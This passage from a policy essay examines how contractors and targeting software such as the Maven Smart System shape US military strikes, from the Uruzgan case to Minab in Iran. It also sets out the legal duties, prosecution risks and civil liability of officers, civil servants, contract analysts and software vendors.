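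Even so, McHale's finding is too generous as worded. The screeners counted no females in a convoy that was carrying women. If Holder is right about the weapons, they also confirmed rifles that did not exist. The word "adolescents" made it easier to think of children as fighters. These mistakes were understandable given what the screeners could see, and they did less harm than the crew's changes and omissions. It is hard to know whether any of them affected the outcome, because the air controller had thought the vehicles hostile before any screener reported on them.

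The primary screener had no way to speak to the captain, and the strike surprised her. She had a chat link to Kandahar, where the military lawyer reached much the same view of the vehicles about an hour after she did, but she told McHale that it wasn't her job to second-guess military commanders. An airman in her position might well have felt the same, and there was no uniformed primary screener in the investigation to compare her with.

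## What targeting software changes about the contractor's part

The primary screener over Uruzgan could influence only the strike she was working on, and only through people who chose which of her observations to pass on. Since 2017 the Pentagon has been moving part of her job into software, which scans the images first and marks possible targets. An engineer at a company that builds this software can affect thousands of decisions at once, most of which he will never hear about.

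### From a sensor to a proposed target

The best-documented of these systems is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies to Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that ECS Federal also worked on. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains how the system works, partly from Palantir's unpublished documents.

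The system first gathers data, which in 2024 came from 179 sources at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the command that runs American operations in the Middle East. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from labelled examples, then search satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each potential target. When a user selects a box, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike what is inside it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack from the same screen and watches the result.

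The software can also send strike requests up the chain of command for approval, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. In a talk reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that in Iran the software drew up courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

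People used to do nearly all of this. Analysts counted vehicles in images, consulted printouts from terminals in different places and moved each detection by hand through eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said they spent about 97 per cent of their time assembling the data and 3 per cent analysing it. Analysts are still responsible for checking the software's labels. In a unit like John's at Hurlburt Field, the software could take over much of the watching, and the screener would mostly confirm or reject what it found.

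Palantir has since added language models, which let an analyst ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The system has so far used Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon and Anthropic have fallen out over the limits on the model's use.

The usual measure of how much staff the software saves is Probasco's comparison of two targeting cells, the groups that choose targets and assign weapons to them. She reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its cell, matched the performance of a cell in the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. With the smaller cell, a commander also needs the agreement of far fewer people.

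The comparison is loose because the Iraq cell was fighting a war, while the corps was running exercises that ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. Probasco deliberately left out operational details, and she gives no figures for how often either cell was wrong. The count of 20 people also excludes the work of at least 21 companies that helped develop the system.

### What the vendor can decide

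A computer-vision model's accuracy depends on the images its makers trained it on. The first Maven models found fewer than 30 per cent of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Soldiers in Probasco's study noticed that one algorithm got worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Some operators switched algorithms off when they saw the accuracy drop. These users were experienced and had the developers close by, and a new user in a hurry might not notice a drop in accuracy.

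Someone also has to set the minimum confidence score at which the software displays a box. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region contains 10,000 trucks, of which 100 carry missiles. At a low threshold, the model might mark 90 of the missile trucks and 2 per cent of the ordinary ones. The user would see 288 boxes, fewer than a third of them correct. At a higher threshold, the model might mark 70 missile trucks and only 0.2 per cent of the ordinary ones. The user would then see about 90 boxes, more than three-quarters of them correct. An approver cannot tell from a single yellow box which threshold was used.

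The same problem arises when software scores people. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through, a system rates residents from 1 to 10 and classes anyone who scores seven or more as a member of the enemy force. An analyst has three minutes to review one man's file, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. The story is a warning, not evidence of how any real unit works, but it shows why the cut-off matters. Whoever set it at seven decided which residents would be labelled as enemy before the analyst opened their files, and therefore which ones she would have to clear.

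Ranking rules and screen design have a similar effect. A contractor who ranks targets for a busy junior officer can settle much of her decision, and a ranking rule could do the same for every officer who uses the software. CSIS describes Maven as ranking weapons for a target the user has already picked. It is less clear how far the software also ranks targets. The screen design determines whether the approver sees, for example, the date of the image a box is based on without looking for it.

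A vendor could make all these choices, but there is much less evidence about which ones Palantir has made. Probasco says it became the main supplier of the interface and the workflow software, so it probably has most influence over the screen. Several companies supplied the detection models, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a government body, handled their production from 2022. According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, Palantir kept the rights to its core platform, while the government got the rights to the Maven-specific logic on top. If so, the government could own rules it did not write. There seems to be no public information on who sets Maven's detection thresholds.

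The government would also have had trouble moving the work to another company. Poulson (2023) reported in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that the Pentagon justified buying the system without competition that year by naming Palantir as the only suitable supplier.

More is known about the vendors' engineers. Probasco's team watched several of them work alongside soldiers and marines during an exercise, where the engineers taught the troops the system and noted what frustrated them. Palantir engineers said they had also gone with the corps on several deployments abroad. The companies revised the software in 90-day cycles, and another contractor, the MORSE Corporation, ran continuous testing.

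The engineers who sit close to the users influence them by teaching, because a soldier's idea of how far to trust a yellow box may come largely from the engineer who introduced him to it. Nothing in Probasco's account indicates that these engineers also help to pick targets.

### Early use in Somalia and Syria

In November 2026 Airwars published a study of what happened after the Pentagon introduced Maven in Somalia. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, used Manson's reporting to date its arrival at Baledogle, a base for US special forces, to December 2017. He then compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

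| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the extra deaths came from the extra strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The remaining 19 deaths came from a rise of about a third in the average number of civilians killed per strike.

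It is unclear how much Maven contributed to either change. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, removing a requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be hurt. The think tank New America counted 13 US strikes and raids in 2016, 38 in 2017 and 47 in 2018 (Defense One, 2019), so the steepest rise came before Maven could have caused it. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more widely. Any of these changes could have raised the toll per strike, and the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used the software.

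The data do support Shabibi's more careful conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, although its advocates say it does. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but offered no figures for Somalia.

In October 2019, during the raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

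The captain in Uruzgan had heard about the three vehicles from a crew that was already watching them. At Barisha a person still decided to attack, but he might not have known about the vehicle without the software.

### Iran and the school at Minab

The United States used Maven on a far larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks they were striking 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor (2026). O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month. Hudson, in Foreign Policy in Focus, put the number of US strikes at 13,500 and said that Maven had supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target or only that somebody viewed the target on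 its map, so Hudson's figure doesn't show how many targets Maven proposed.

On 9 March, nine days into the war, the deputy defense secretary wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

By then, people were asking whether the software had contributed to the worst known American mistake of the war. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Most of what is known comes from officials who described the internal review to journalists. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report of what they said.

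US databases had listed the site as military for years, because the school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound. A wall seems to have separated the school from the compound by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon had since cut CENTCOM's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. With Maven, staff compiled and vetted targets in minutes instead of hours. Some expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the site's outdated listing.

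Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It later added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this almost as an admission. A company can reasonably improve a product after an accident it did not cause, but the new feature suggests that such a check was possible and that the system was used in war without it.

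The customer may have been the one who left out features that protect civilians. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for them and so don't get them.

Several commentators have objected to blaming the software at all. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes this view to former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. These commentators are right that people supplied the bad data and cut the staff. But if Bloomberg's sources are accurate, some CENTCOM staff also thought the software was checking the data, while its maker thought that was CENTCOM's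 job.

The role of Palantir's employees is unknown. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon has not published an answer. Erfan's account doesn't mention any vendor engineer helping to choose or review the site. Palantir engineers may well have been working at CENTCOM, but this is an inference from how the company supported a different unit, the 18th Airborne Corps.

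### Whether approving is the same as deciding

The Pentagon has answered its critics by saying that people make the decisions. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans had approved the strike. Palantir takes the same position. One of its executives told the BBC that military customers decide who gets to make which decision, according to *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, company representatives described to Rozouvan in May 2026 a process in which a person approves the target and the software can connect everything else, from the sensor to the weapon.

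Because the approver works for the government, this answers the formal question in US law, but not the Policy Letter's concern about contractors whose work is so complete that it pre-empts the official's decision. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

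They have a good case, and speed is only part of it. An approver with plenty of time could reject a bad target, but she still couldn't see the targets the software had failed to mark, or know that the same fault had appeared on many other screens. A screener's mistake usually affects one mission, and a colleague watching the same video may catch it, whereas a designer's mistake recurs wherever the same conditions do until somebody compares enough cases to notice a pattern. A designer's improvement spreads just as widely, which is the best argument for the software. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point to O'Connor, that design flaws can easily lead to outsized problems because the software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

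Checking a software designer's work requires records of many strikes, including what the software proposed and what was actually at the target. The US military may not have these records. After strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a spokesperson told Airwars that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

The Pentagon's purchasing rules do little to require such a check. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an imaginary AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning stage of the department's main route for buying software. At each step they checked whether the rules specified what officials should write down or decide. The rules on human oversight were mostly in supplementary documents, outside the plans and reviews that a programme must complete, so each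 programme office had to interpret them itself. Guidance was also weak or missing on training data and on what to do when a model's performance declines.

An office that did only what the core rules require could apparently buy a targeting system without testing whether its approvers catch the software's mistakes. Lugo and Davis studied documents, however, and a conscientious office could do more than the documents demand.

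## Legal duties and liability of officers and contractors

If a strike kills the wrong people, the rules on what can happen to those involved matter more than the rules on what the Pentagon may buy. People often confuse four questions: whether a person must obey an order, whether he must refuse an unlawful one, whether prosecutors can charge him with a crime, and whether victims can sue him for money. A US officer has a strict duty to obey and faces almost no risk from a lawsuit. A company analyst can resign in the middle of a war, but his employer may have to defend his work before a jury.

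### What an officer owes

A service member who wilfully disobeys a lawful order commits a crime under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal and disciplinary law of the US armed forces. A court-martial, or military trial, can imprison her, and she can't avoid the charge by resigning on the spot.

The duty to obey covers only lawful orders. But military law presumes that an order is lawful, so a subordinate who refuses one risks a military judge disagreeing with her. The presumption doesn't apply to a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any person of ordinary sense would recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A subordinate has to refuse such an order and has no defence if she obeys it.

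Few mistaken strikes involve an obviously unlawful order. The captain in Uruzgan believed that fighters in three vehicles were encircling his men, and a pilot who heard the same account would have had no obvious ground for refusing to fire. The duty to refuse protects people against atrocities, but it does much less to prevent strikes based on mistakes about who or what is on the ground. Contractors mostly work on gathering and interpreting that information.

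Commanders also have duties concerning their subordinates' conduct. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in the memo *Brief Overview of the Law of War* that commanders must take appropriate measures within their power, such as training, guidance, investigation and discipline, to control their forces and prevent violations. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who knew or should have known that his forces were committing war crimes, and who failed to stop or punish them, can be criminally responsible himself. Commanders have fewer measures available for controlling a company's analyst. A commander can have the analyst's conduct investigated but can't demote him, and only the contracting officer can enforce the contract.

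### What the contract requires

A company employee has no military rank or enlistment, and his duties come mostly from the contract between his employer and the government. The Pentagon set out the usual terms for work with US forces abroad in DFARS's *Contractor Personnel Supporting U.S. Armed Forces Deployed Outside the United States* (2023), a standard clause in its supplement to the federal purchasing rules.

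Under the clause, the company must comply with the law of war and make sure that its employees do the same. It must also make sure that they follow the orders of the combatant commander, the officer in charge of a command such as AFRICOM. An employee abroad therefore has to follow some military orders, but he owes that duty to his employer, which owes it to the government. The company must also train its employees in the law of war, run an effective programme to prevent violations, and report alleged offences under the Uniform Code or the main federal statute on contractors' crimes abroad.

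The word "effective" has never been clearly defined. When the Pentagon added law-of-war training and reporting to its contract rules, one respondent asked what metrics would show whether a company's training worked. The department answered that the goal was to prevent violations, but named no metric. Another respondent wanted reporting to commanders to be optional for individual employees, but the department insisted that it be mandatory, according to the Federal Register (2009).

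The main sanction in the clause is removal. The contracting officer can make the company replace, at its own expense, anyone who breaks the contract's requirements or interferes with "mission accomplishment". An analyst who repeatedly declined to confirm targets might fit that description, as might one who repeatedly confirmed the wrong ones. Employees may "terminate employment at any time", and the company must post notice of this right in the workplace. The company is less free to leave, because it must keep essential services going during operations.

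The clause would not have applied to John or to the primary screener in the Uruzgan case, because it covers only work outside the United States. Their duties depended on their employers' contracts, but they probably also had to report suspected violations of the law of war. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) quotes a 2006 directive that required contractors "assigned to or accompanying" a part of the department to report such violations through their chain of command. The department issued a new version of that directive in 2020.

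Newer contracts for work abroad may also differ. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, replaced the supplement's rules on foreign purchasing from 17 February 2026 through its *Class Deviation* (2026). The change removed the text of the subpart that had told officials when to use the clause. The same duties could still appear elsewhere in the rewritten rules, but a company that signed a contract this autumn has not necessarily accepted them in this form.

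### Which courts can try a civilian

Civilian contractors abroad can be subject to military as well as ordinary criminal law. Since a 2006 amendment, the Uniform Code of Military Justice has covered civilians who accompany the armed forces in a contingency operation, a legal designation the government can give a campaign without declaring war. In principle, a court-martial could therefore try a company's analyst working at a base in a war zone. An American civilian would probably challenge the trial on constitutional grounds because a court-martial has no ordinary jury, so prosecutors might prefer a federal court.

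Federal prosecutors can use two statutes against contractors abroad, and the company must explain both to most of its staff before they deploy. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act covers conduct abroad that would carry more than a year in prison if committed on territory under federal jurisdiction. The War Crimes Act covers American civilians as well as service members. The host country may also prosecute a contractor, unless an international agreement gives him immunity.

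An analyst at Hurlburt Field is not covered by the Uniform Code, because he isn't with a force "in the field", or by the extraterritorial statute, because he hasn't acted abroad in the sense it requires. The War Crimes Act and ordinary American criminal law still apply to him. His words can reach a drone crew as fast as those of an analyst in Kenya, so their legal positions differ for reasons that have little to do with what each can cause.

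Neither a military analyst nor a contractor is likely to face charges for an honest error. A screener who mistakes a broom for a rifle has not committed a war crime, nor has an officer who relies on that report. Military discipline matters more than criminal law for such mistakes. After the Uruzgan strike, General McChrystal reprimanded or admonished six officers without having to prove that any of them had committed a crime. He could not discipline SAIC's screener this way. The closest equivalent would have been for a contracting officer to have her removed.

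### An analyst's status under the law of war

Unlike uniformed officers, civilian contractors lack the combatant's privilege under the law of war, the immunity that stops an enemy from prosecuting soldiers for lawful acts of war. They also lose protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Kels stressed that taking part is not itself a war crime. But a country in which a strike kills someone could try the contractor for murder under its own law.

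What counts as taking a direct part in hostilities is often unclear. The International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance on the question in 2009, and Kels cited the controversy over it as a sign that the concept "defies easy definition". For an analyst, much depends on how closely the information is tied to a particular attack. An analyst who gives a drone crew the position of a man they are about to hit is probably taking a direct part, because the attack relies on that information. An analyst who studies last month's video to learn when a market opens is much further from any attack. A screener might do both kinds of work in a single shift without being told when his status changed.

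Kels collected several arguments for a less strict position. The Third Geneva Convention gives prisoner-of-war status to civilian members of military aircraft crews, and Ian Henderson, an Australian air force officer, argued that it would make little sense to withdraw that status once they took part in fighting. The Pentagon's manual likewise treats people authorised to accompany the armed forces as entitled to it. But prisoner-of-war status mainly governs how a captor treats a prisoner and doesn't necessarily prevent a murder charge. Henderson went further for wars against armed groups, arguing that a government may decide who fights for it and that those people should have something equivalent to the combatant's privilege.

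A foreign prosecutor would not have to accept that theory. A government civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities faces the same legal risk as a contractor, which is why much of the earlier debate was about the CIA. An analyst in Florida faces little danger of prosecution until he travels abroad.

### Who can sue over a strike

Officers are better protected from civil suits than contractors are. Victims can seldom sue the US government over a strike, because Congress kept the government's immunity for claims that arise in a foreign country and for combat activities in wartime. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* explains that federal employees are also immune for harm they cause within the scope of their work. A court-made rule, the Feres doctrine, stops service members from suing the government over injuries connected with their service. The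 contracting company is often the only defendant left, and companies have tried for decades to claim the government's immunity.

Contractors had their first large legal success in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father blamed the escape hatch, which opened outwards as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is immune from a design-defect claim if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not. The Court included the last condition because total immunity might have tempted companies to keep quiet about risks.

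The court gave an air conditioner as a contrasting example. If the government specifies the unit's cooling capacity but not its design, the manufacturer can meet both the contract and the state's safety law, so it has no immunity.

*Saleh v. Titan*, a 2009 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave companies much wider protection. Under *Saleh*, nobody could sue a company over its part in wartime combat activities if the military retained command authority over them. This applied whether or not the military had ordered the conduct that the victim complained about. A screener on an Air Force mission would have fit this description well. The Army command suspected the Uruzgan screener of hedging for fear of liability, but it was writing soon after *Saleh*, when a lawsuit posed fairly little risk to her or SAIC.

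The suspicion would be more reasonable now, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In November 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan working for a subcontractor of the American company Fluor, detonated a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield. He killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him. The military had approved Nayeb for employment despite knowing about his past with the Taliban, but it had required Fluor to escort him outside his work site. An Army investigation found that Fluor had let him walk around unwatched for nearly an hour and borrow tools he didn't need, which he used to build the bomb.

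A lower court dismissed Hencely's suit under a rule taken from *Saleh*. In April 2026 the Supreme Court reinstated it by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue, and that the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely was suing over. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026), the ruling also overturned the Washington court's test from *Saleh*. Congress could restore the wider protection by statute, as it has done for companies that test atomic weapons.

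*Hencely* did not involve a strike, so applying it to one requires some argument. If victims of a strike sued a screener's employer over his mistaken assessment, the company would answer that the military decided to fire. The victims could reply that they were suing over the assessment, not the decision to fire. *Badilla v. Midwest Air Traffic*, an earlier appeals-court case that the Supreme Court quoted with approval, would give them some support. That case arose after a cargo plane crashed near Kabul in 2010, killing all eight people on board, and their families blamed a company's air traffic controller. Jenner & Block's *SCOTUS Denies Cert in Case about Preemption When Military Contractors Perform Combat-Related Functions* explains that the company lost its immunity because the military had not directed the controller's actions, but had only approved the general standards he worked under.

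The Air Force has much the same relation to a screener. It tells him to report what he sees but lets him judge what he is seeing. On this reasoning, his employer would have no immunity for a careless report, and that seems the better reading of *Hencely*.

The trial would still be difficult. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that Fluor would blame the military for giving Nayeb access to the base, and that a jury might then judge commanders' wartime decisions, with sensitive documents as evidence. A company sued over a strike would have even more reason to blame whoever approved it. A judge might dismiss such a case before trial as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President.

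The ruling may also change what companies want from their analysts. A company is safest if it has done exactly what the government told it to do. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expected contractors to reconsider their approach to risk and their prices. They might also reasonably ask for more detailed instructions and discourage employees from departing from them. Cautious instructions would then make analysts more careful, but instructions to confirm targets quickly would give analysts and their employers a legal reason to comply.

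### The verdict over Abu Ghraib

Foreign victims lost another route to the courts a few months later. In 2008 several Iraqis sued CACI, an American military contractor, over torture at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. After 16 years and five appeals, two of their 20 original claims were left, Just Security reported. Both were under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in US courts over some breaches of international law. In 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and other cruel treatment, and awarded three plaintiffs $14 million each. No other suit by victims of post-September 11 torture has reached trial, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs.

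The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia, upheld the verdict in March 2026. In June, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) removed the verdict's legal basis. The plaintiffs in *Cisco* alleged that the technology company had developed surveillance tools that the Chinese government used to identify and catch them because of their religious beliefs. The Supreme Court held that judges may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. At most, the statute still supports claims for three wrongs that eighteenth-century lawyers recognised: piracy, violating a safe conduct and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

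The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) summarises the Iraqis' next argument, which was that CACI had behaved like pirates by pursuing profit through cruelty, without a sovereign's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign sovereign. On 28 August the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment and ordered the case dismissed in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026). The judges gave no reason to doubt the jury's view of the facts. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so the plaintiffs can in theory sue on some other ground, but after 18 years that may be of little use to them.

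*Cisco* probably matters less than *Hencely* to victims of a mistaken strike, because they would usually allege negligence, which is a matter for state law. The Iraqis' state-law claims were no longer part of the case when the Supreme Court made such claims easier to bring.

### One strike, five people

Suppose a US drone hits a truck abroad during a contingency operation and kills a family. Targeting software had marked the truck as a missile carrier after a vendor's engineer in California lowered the detection threshold without telling the government. One company's analyst, at a base in the region, passed the truck's position to the drone crew. Another company's analyst, in Florida, typed that he could see rifles. A civil servant at a headquarters in the United States checked the target file, and an Air Force officer approved the strike.

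If all five made honest mistakes, prosecutors would have no good case against any of them. The officer's superiors could reprimand her, and the civil servant's agency could discipline him. A contracting officer could have the analysts removed if the Florida contract gave the government that power. The engineer would answer to his employer.

The family could not successfully sue the officer or the civil servant. It could sue the analysts' employers under state law, since a company is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The judge would have to decide whether to apply the law of an American state or of the country where the deaths occurred. In *Hencely*, the parties avoided that problem because both relied on South Carolina law.

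The vendor would be in an especially weak position in this example. *Boyle* might protect the company if the government had approved the threshold after hearing about its dangers, but the company has no such defence for a change it didn't disclose. *Boyle* doesn't normally cover stock products either, so a vendor that sells the government the same software it sells everyone else may have less protection than one that builds to order.

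Contractors' liability is less clear for software faults that nobody chose. In 1993 a California court barred a suit over an American missile that missed its target in Kuwait and killed six Marines, because the government had been closely involved in making the missile. Twenty years later, a New Jersey court refused to protect the manufacturer of a faulty machine gun, reasoning that a manufacturing error is not a government decision. A detection model that fails in unfamiliar terrain could resemble either case, depending on how closely officials had supervised its training.

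If everyone knew the truck held a family and no missile, the officer's order would be manifestly unlawful, and the crew would have to refuse it. A court-martial could try the officer. The civil servant and both analysts could face charges in federal court for knowingly helping, and the analyst abroad could also face a court-martial. The engineer could in principle face charges too, but he would be the hardest to convict because he never sees the targets and would seldom know what a given target contained.

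| | Who can give orders, and how they enforce them | Who can prosecute | Who can sue over a careless mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force officer | Military superiors, by court-martial or discipline | Military courts; federal courts for war crimes | In practice, nobody |
| Civil servant in the United States | Agency superiors, by discipline or dismissal | Federal courts; possibly foreign courts | In practice, nobody |
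| Contractor analyst in Florida | His employer, by dismissal; the government only through the contract | Federal courts; possibly foreign courts | Victims, usually by suing his employer |
| Contractor analyst abroad | His employer, by dismissal; the combatant commander through the contract | Military courts in a declared war or contingency operation; federal courts; the host country unless an agreement bars it | Victims, usually by suing his employer |
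| Vendor's engineer | His employer, by dismissal | Federal courts; possibly foreign courts | Victims, usually by suing the vendor, which may have a *Boyle* defence |

The victims in the last column include American troops. If the truck had been carrying US soldiers, their families could have sued the companies but not the government.

### Weaker, equal and stronger duties

Contractors have a weaker duty to obey than officers do. A company employee who refuses to do what the military wants usually faces dismissal, and can resign first. However, an analyst working abroad may be subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which punishes disobedience as well as violence. It is uncertain how far a military court would apply those provisions to a civilian who has no military superior in the ordinary sense.

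Officers and contractors have about the same duty not to take part in an obvious crime, because the War Crimes Act applies to both service members and civilians. Contractors working in the United States may be less prepared to meet that duty, since the clause that requires law-of-war training applies only abroad. Neither officers nor contractors have a comparable duty to refuse a strike merely because the evidence for it is poor.

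Contractors are more exposed than officers to foreign prosecution and, at least since *Hencely*, to civil suits. In 1804 the Supreme Court made a Navy captain pay damages for seizing a ship on orders that exceeded what Congress had allowed, but statutory immunity would now normally protect federal employees from suits for harm they cause in the course of their work.

Most of that extra exposure falls on the company, which has the money to pay a judgment and may have an agreement that the government will cover it. CACI tried to recover any damages it owed from the United States, and the Fourth Circuit dismissed that claim only because there was no longer a judgment to pay. An analyst who misreads a video is much more likely to be removed from the contract than to appear in court.

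## Who supervises a contractor

An Air Force officer who thinks an airman is misreading drone video can order him to work differently, discipline him or move him to another job. The officer has less direct control over an analyst who works for a company. That analyst answers to the company, and the company answers to a contracting officer, who relies on people inside the unit to report how well the analysts are doing.

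Charles Blanchard, the Air Force's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that command culture often limited the use of contractors more than the "mushy" law on inherently governmental functions did. Commanders know, he said, that they have far more authority to act on a mistake by someone in uniform. He wasn't worried about a few contractors among many analysts, because several people usually watch the same target. He would have been uncomfortable with a contractor telling a commander where the target was, unless the data were clear enough for the commander to confirm it himself. The captain in Uruzgan had no video, so he could not have confirmed anything that way.

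### How far an officer can direct a company's employee

MacAulay-Brown's contract barred its employees from supervising government personnel, and purchasing rules also restrict how government officials supervise contractor employees. Under *Subpart 37.1* (2026), the older text of the federal regulation, officials may not keep a company's employees under "relatively continuous supervision and control" unless Congress has authorised a contract for personal services. The rule is meant to stop agencies from using contracts to get around competitive hiring. An official may still order a specific piece of work and reject the result. The rewritten version, *FAR Overhaul*, makes much the same distinction.

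The older text lists six signs that a contract is for personal services. Most of them applied to John, the analyst at Hurlburt Field. He worked on a government site, his work served the unit's mission directly, airmen did the same job beside him, and the command had needed such analysts for years. He probably also used government equipment. The sixth sign is that the government has to direct the employees to keep control of the function or responsibility for it, and that need is hard to deny when the function is telling a drone crew who has a gun.

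Congress has made an exception that might cover the contractor. The statute, published on GovInfo, allows personal services contracts that directly support a defence intelligence organisation or the special operations command, and contracts with individuals working abroad. *237.104 Personal services contracts*, part of the Pentagon's supplement to federal procurement rules, requires a senior contracting official to approve each contract in writing. The official must find that the services are urgent or unique and that getting them another way would be impractical.

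It is unclear whether the Air Force used this exception at Hurlburt Field. If it did, officers could have directed John's daily work much as they directed an airman's. But the regulation's section on inherently governmental functions doesn't cover such contracts, so the Air Force would have lost that section's protection.

An Air Force spokeswoman told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that military lawyers had defined the contractors' approved roles, and that government personnel oversaw the contractors "in real time and on continual basis". Continual oversight of a person is close to what the purchasing rules forbid without special permission. She may have meant that airmen checked each observation, which the rules allow. Such a check can stop a bad message before the crew reads it, if the airman is as good at reading video as the contractor, but it gives the officer less power over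 the habits that produced the message. Over Uruzgan in 2010, however, the screener was an SAIC contractor who oversaw six enlisted analysts.

A drone crew may not know that a screener is a contractor. To avoid misleading the public or Congress, both versions of the regulation require contractors to identify themselves at meetings and on government telephones, and to mark their documents as contractor products, but neither mentions chat messages.

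### Overloaded officials and uninformative ratings

Jerome Traughber, who once managed the Air Force's purchases of airborne reconnaissance, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that, in his experience, officials examined a company's bid and performance closely and paid incentive fees for good work. "If a contractor wasn't measuring up we'd make a change very quickly," he said. But he acknowledged that during the surge in Afghanistan, with thousands of contracts to oversee, contracting officers and their counterparts inside military units were overwhelmed.

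The Commission on Wartime Contracting, a bipartisan panel set up by Congress, reached the same conclusion in *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011). The Defense Department, the State Department and the US aid agency had more than 260,000 contractor employees in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2010. Across the government, the number of contract specialists rose by only 3 per cent between 1992 and 2009. The commission estimated that waste and fraud had cost at least $31 billion, and found that the government sometimes used contractors to manage other contractors. It recommended a trained staff of contract managers who could deploy at the start of a war. The Defense Department agreed and told the Senate that September that it was taking steps to create one.

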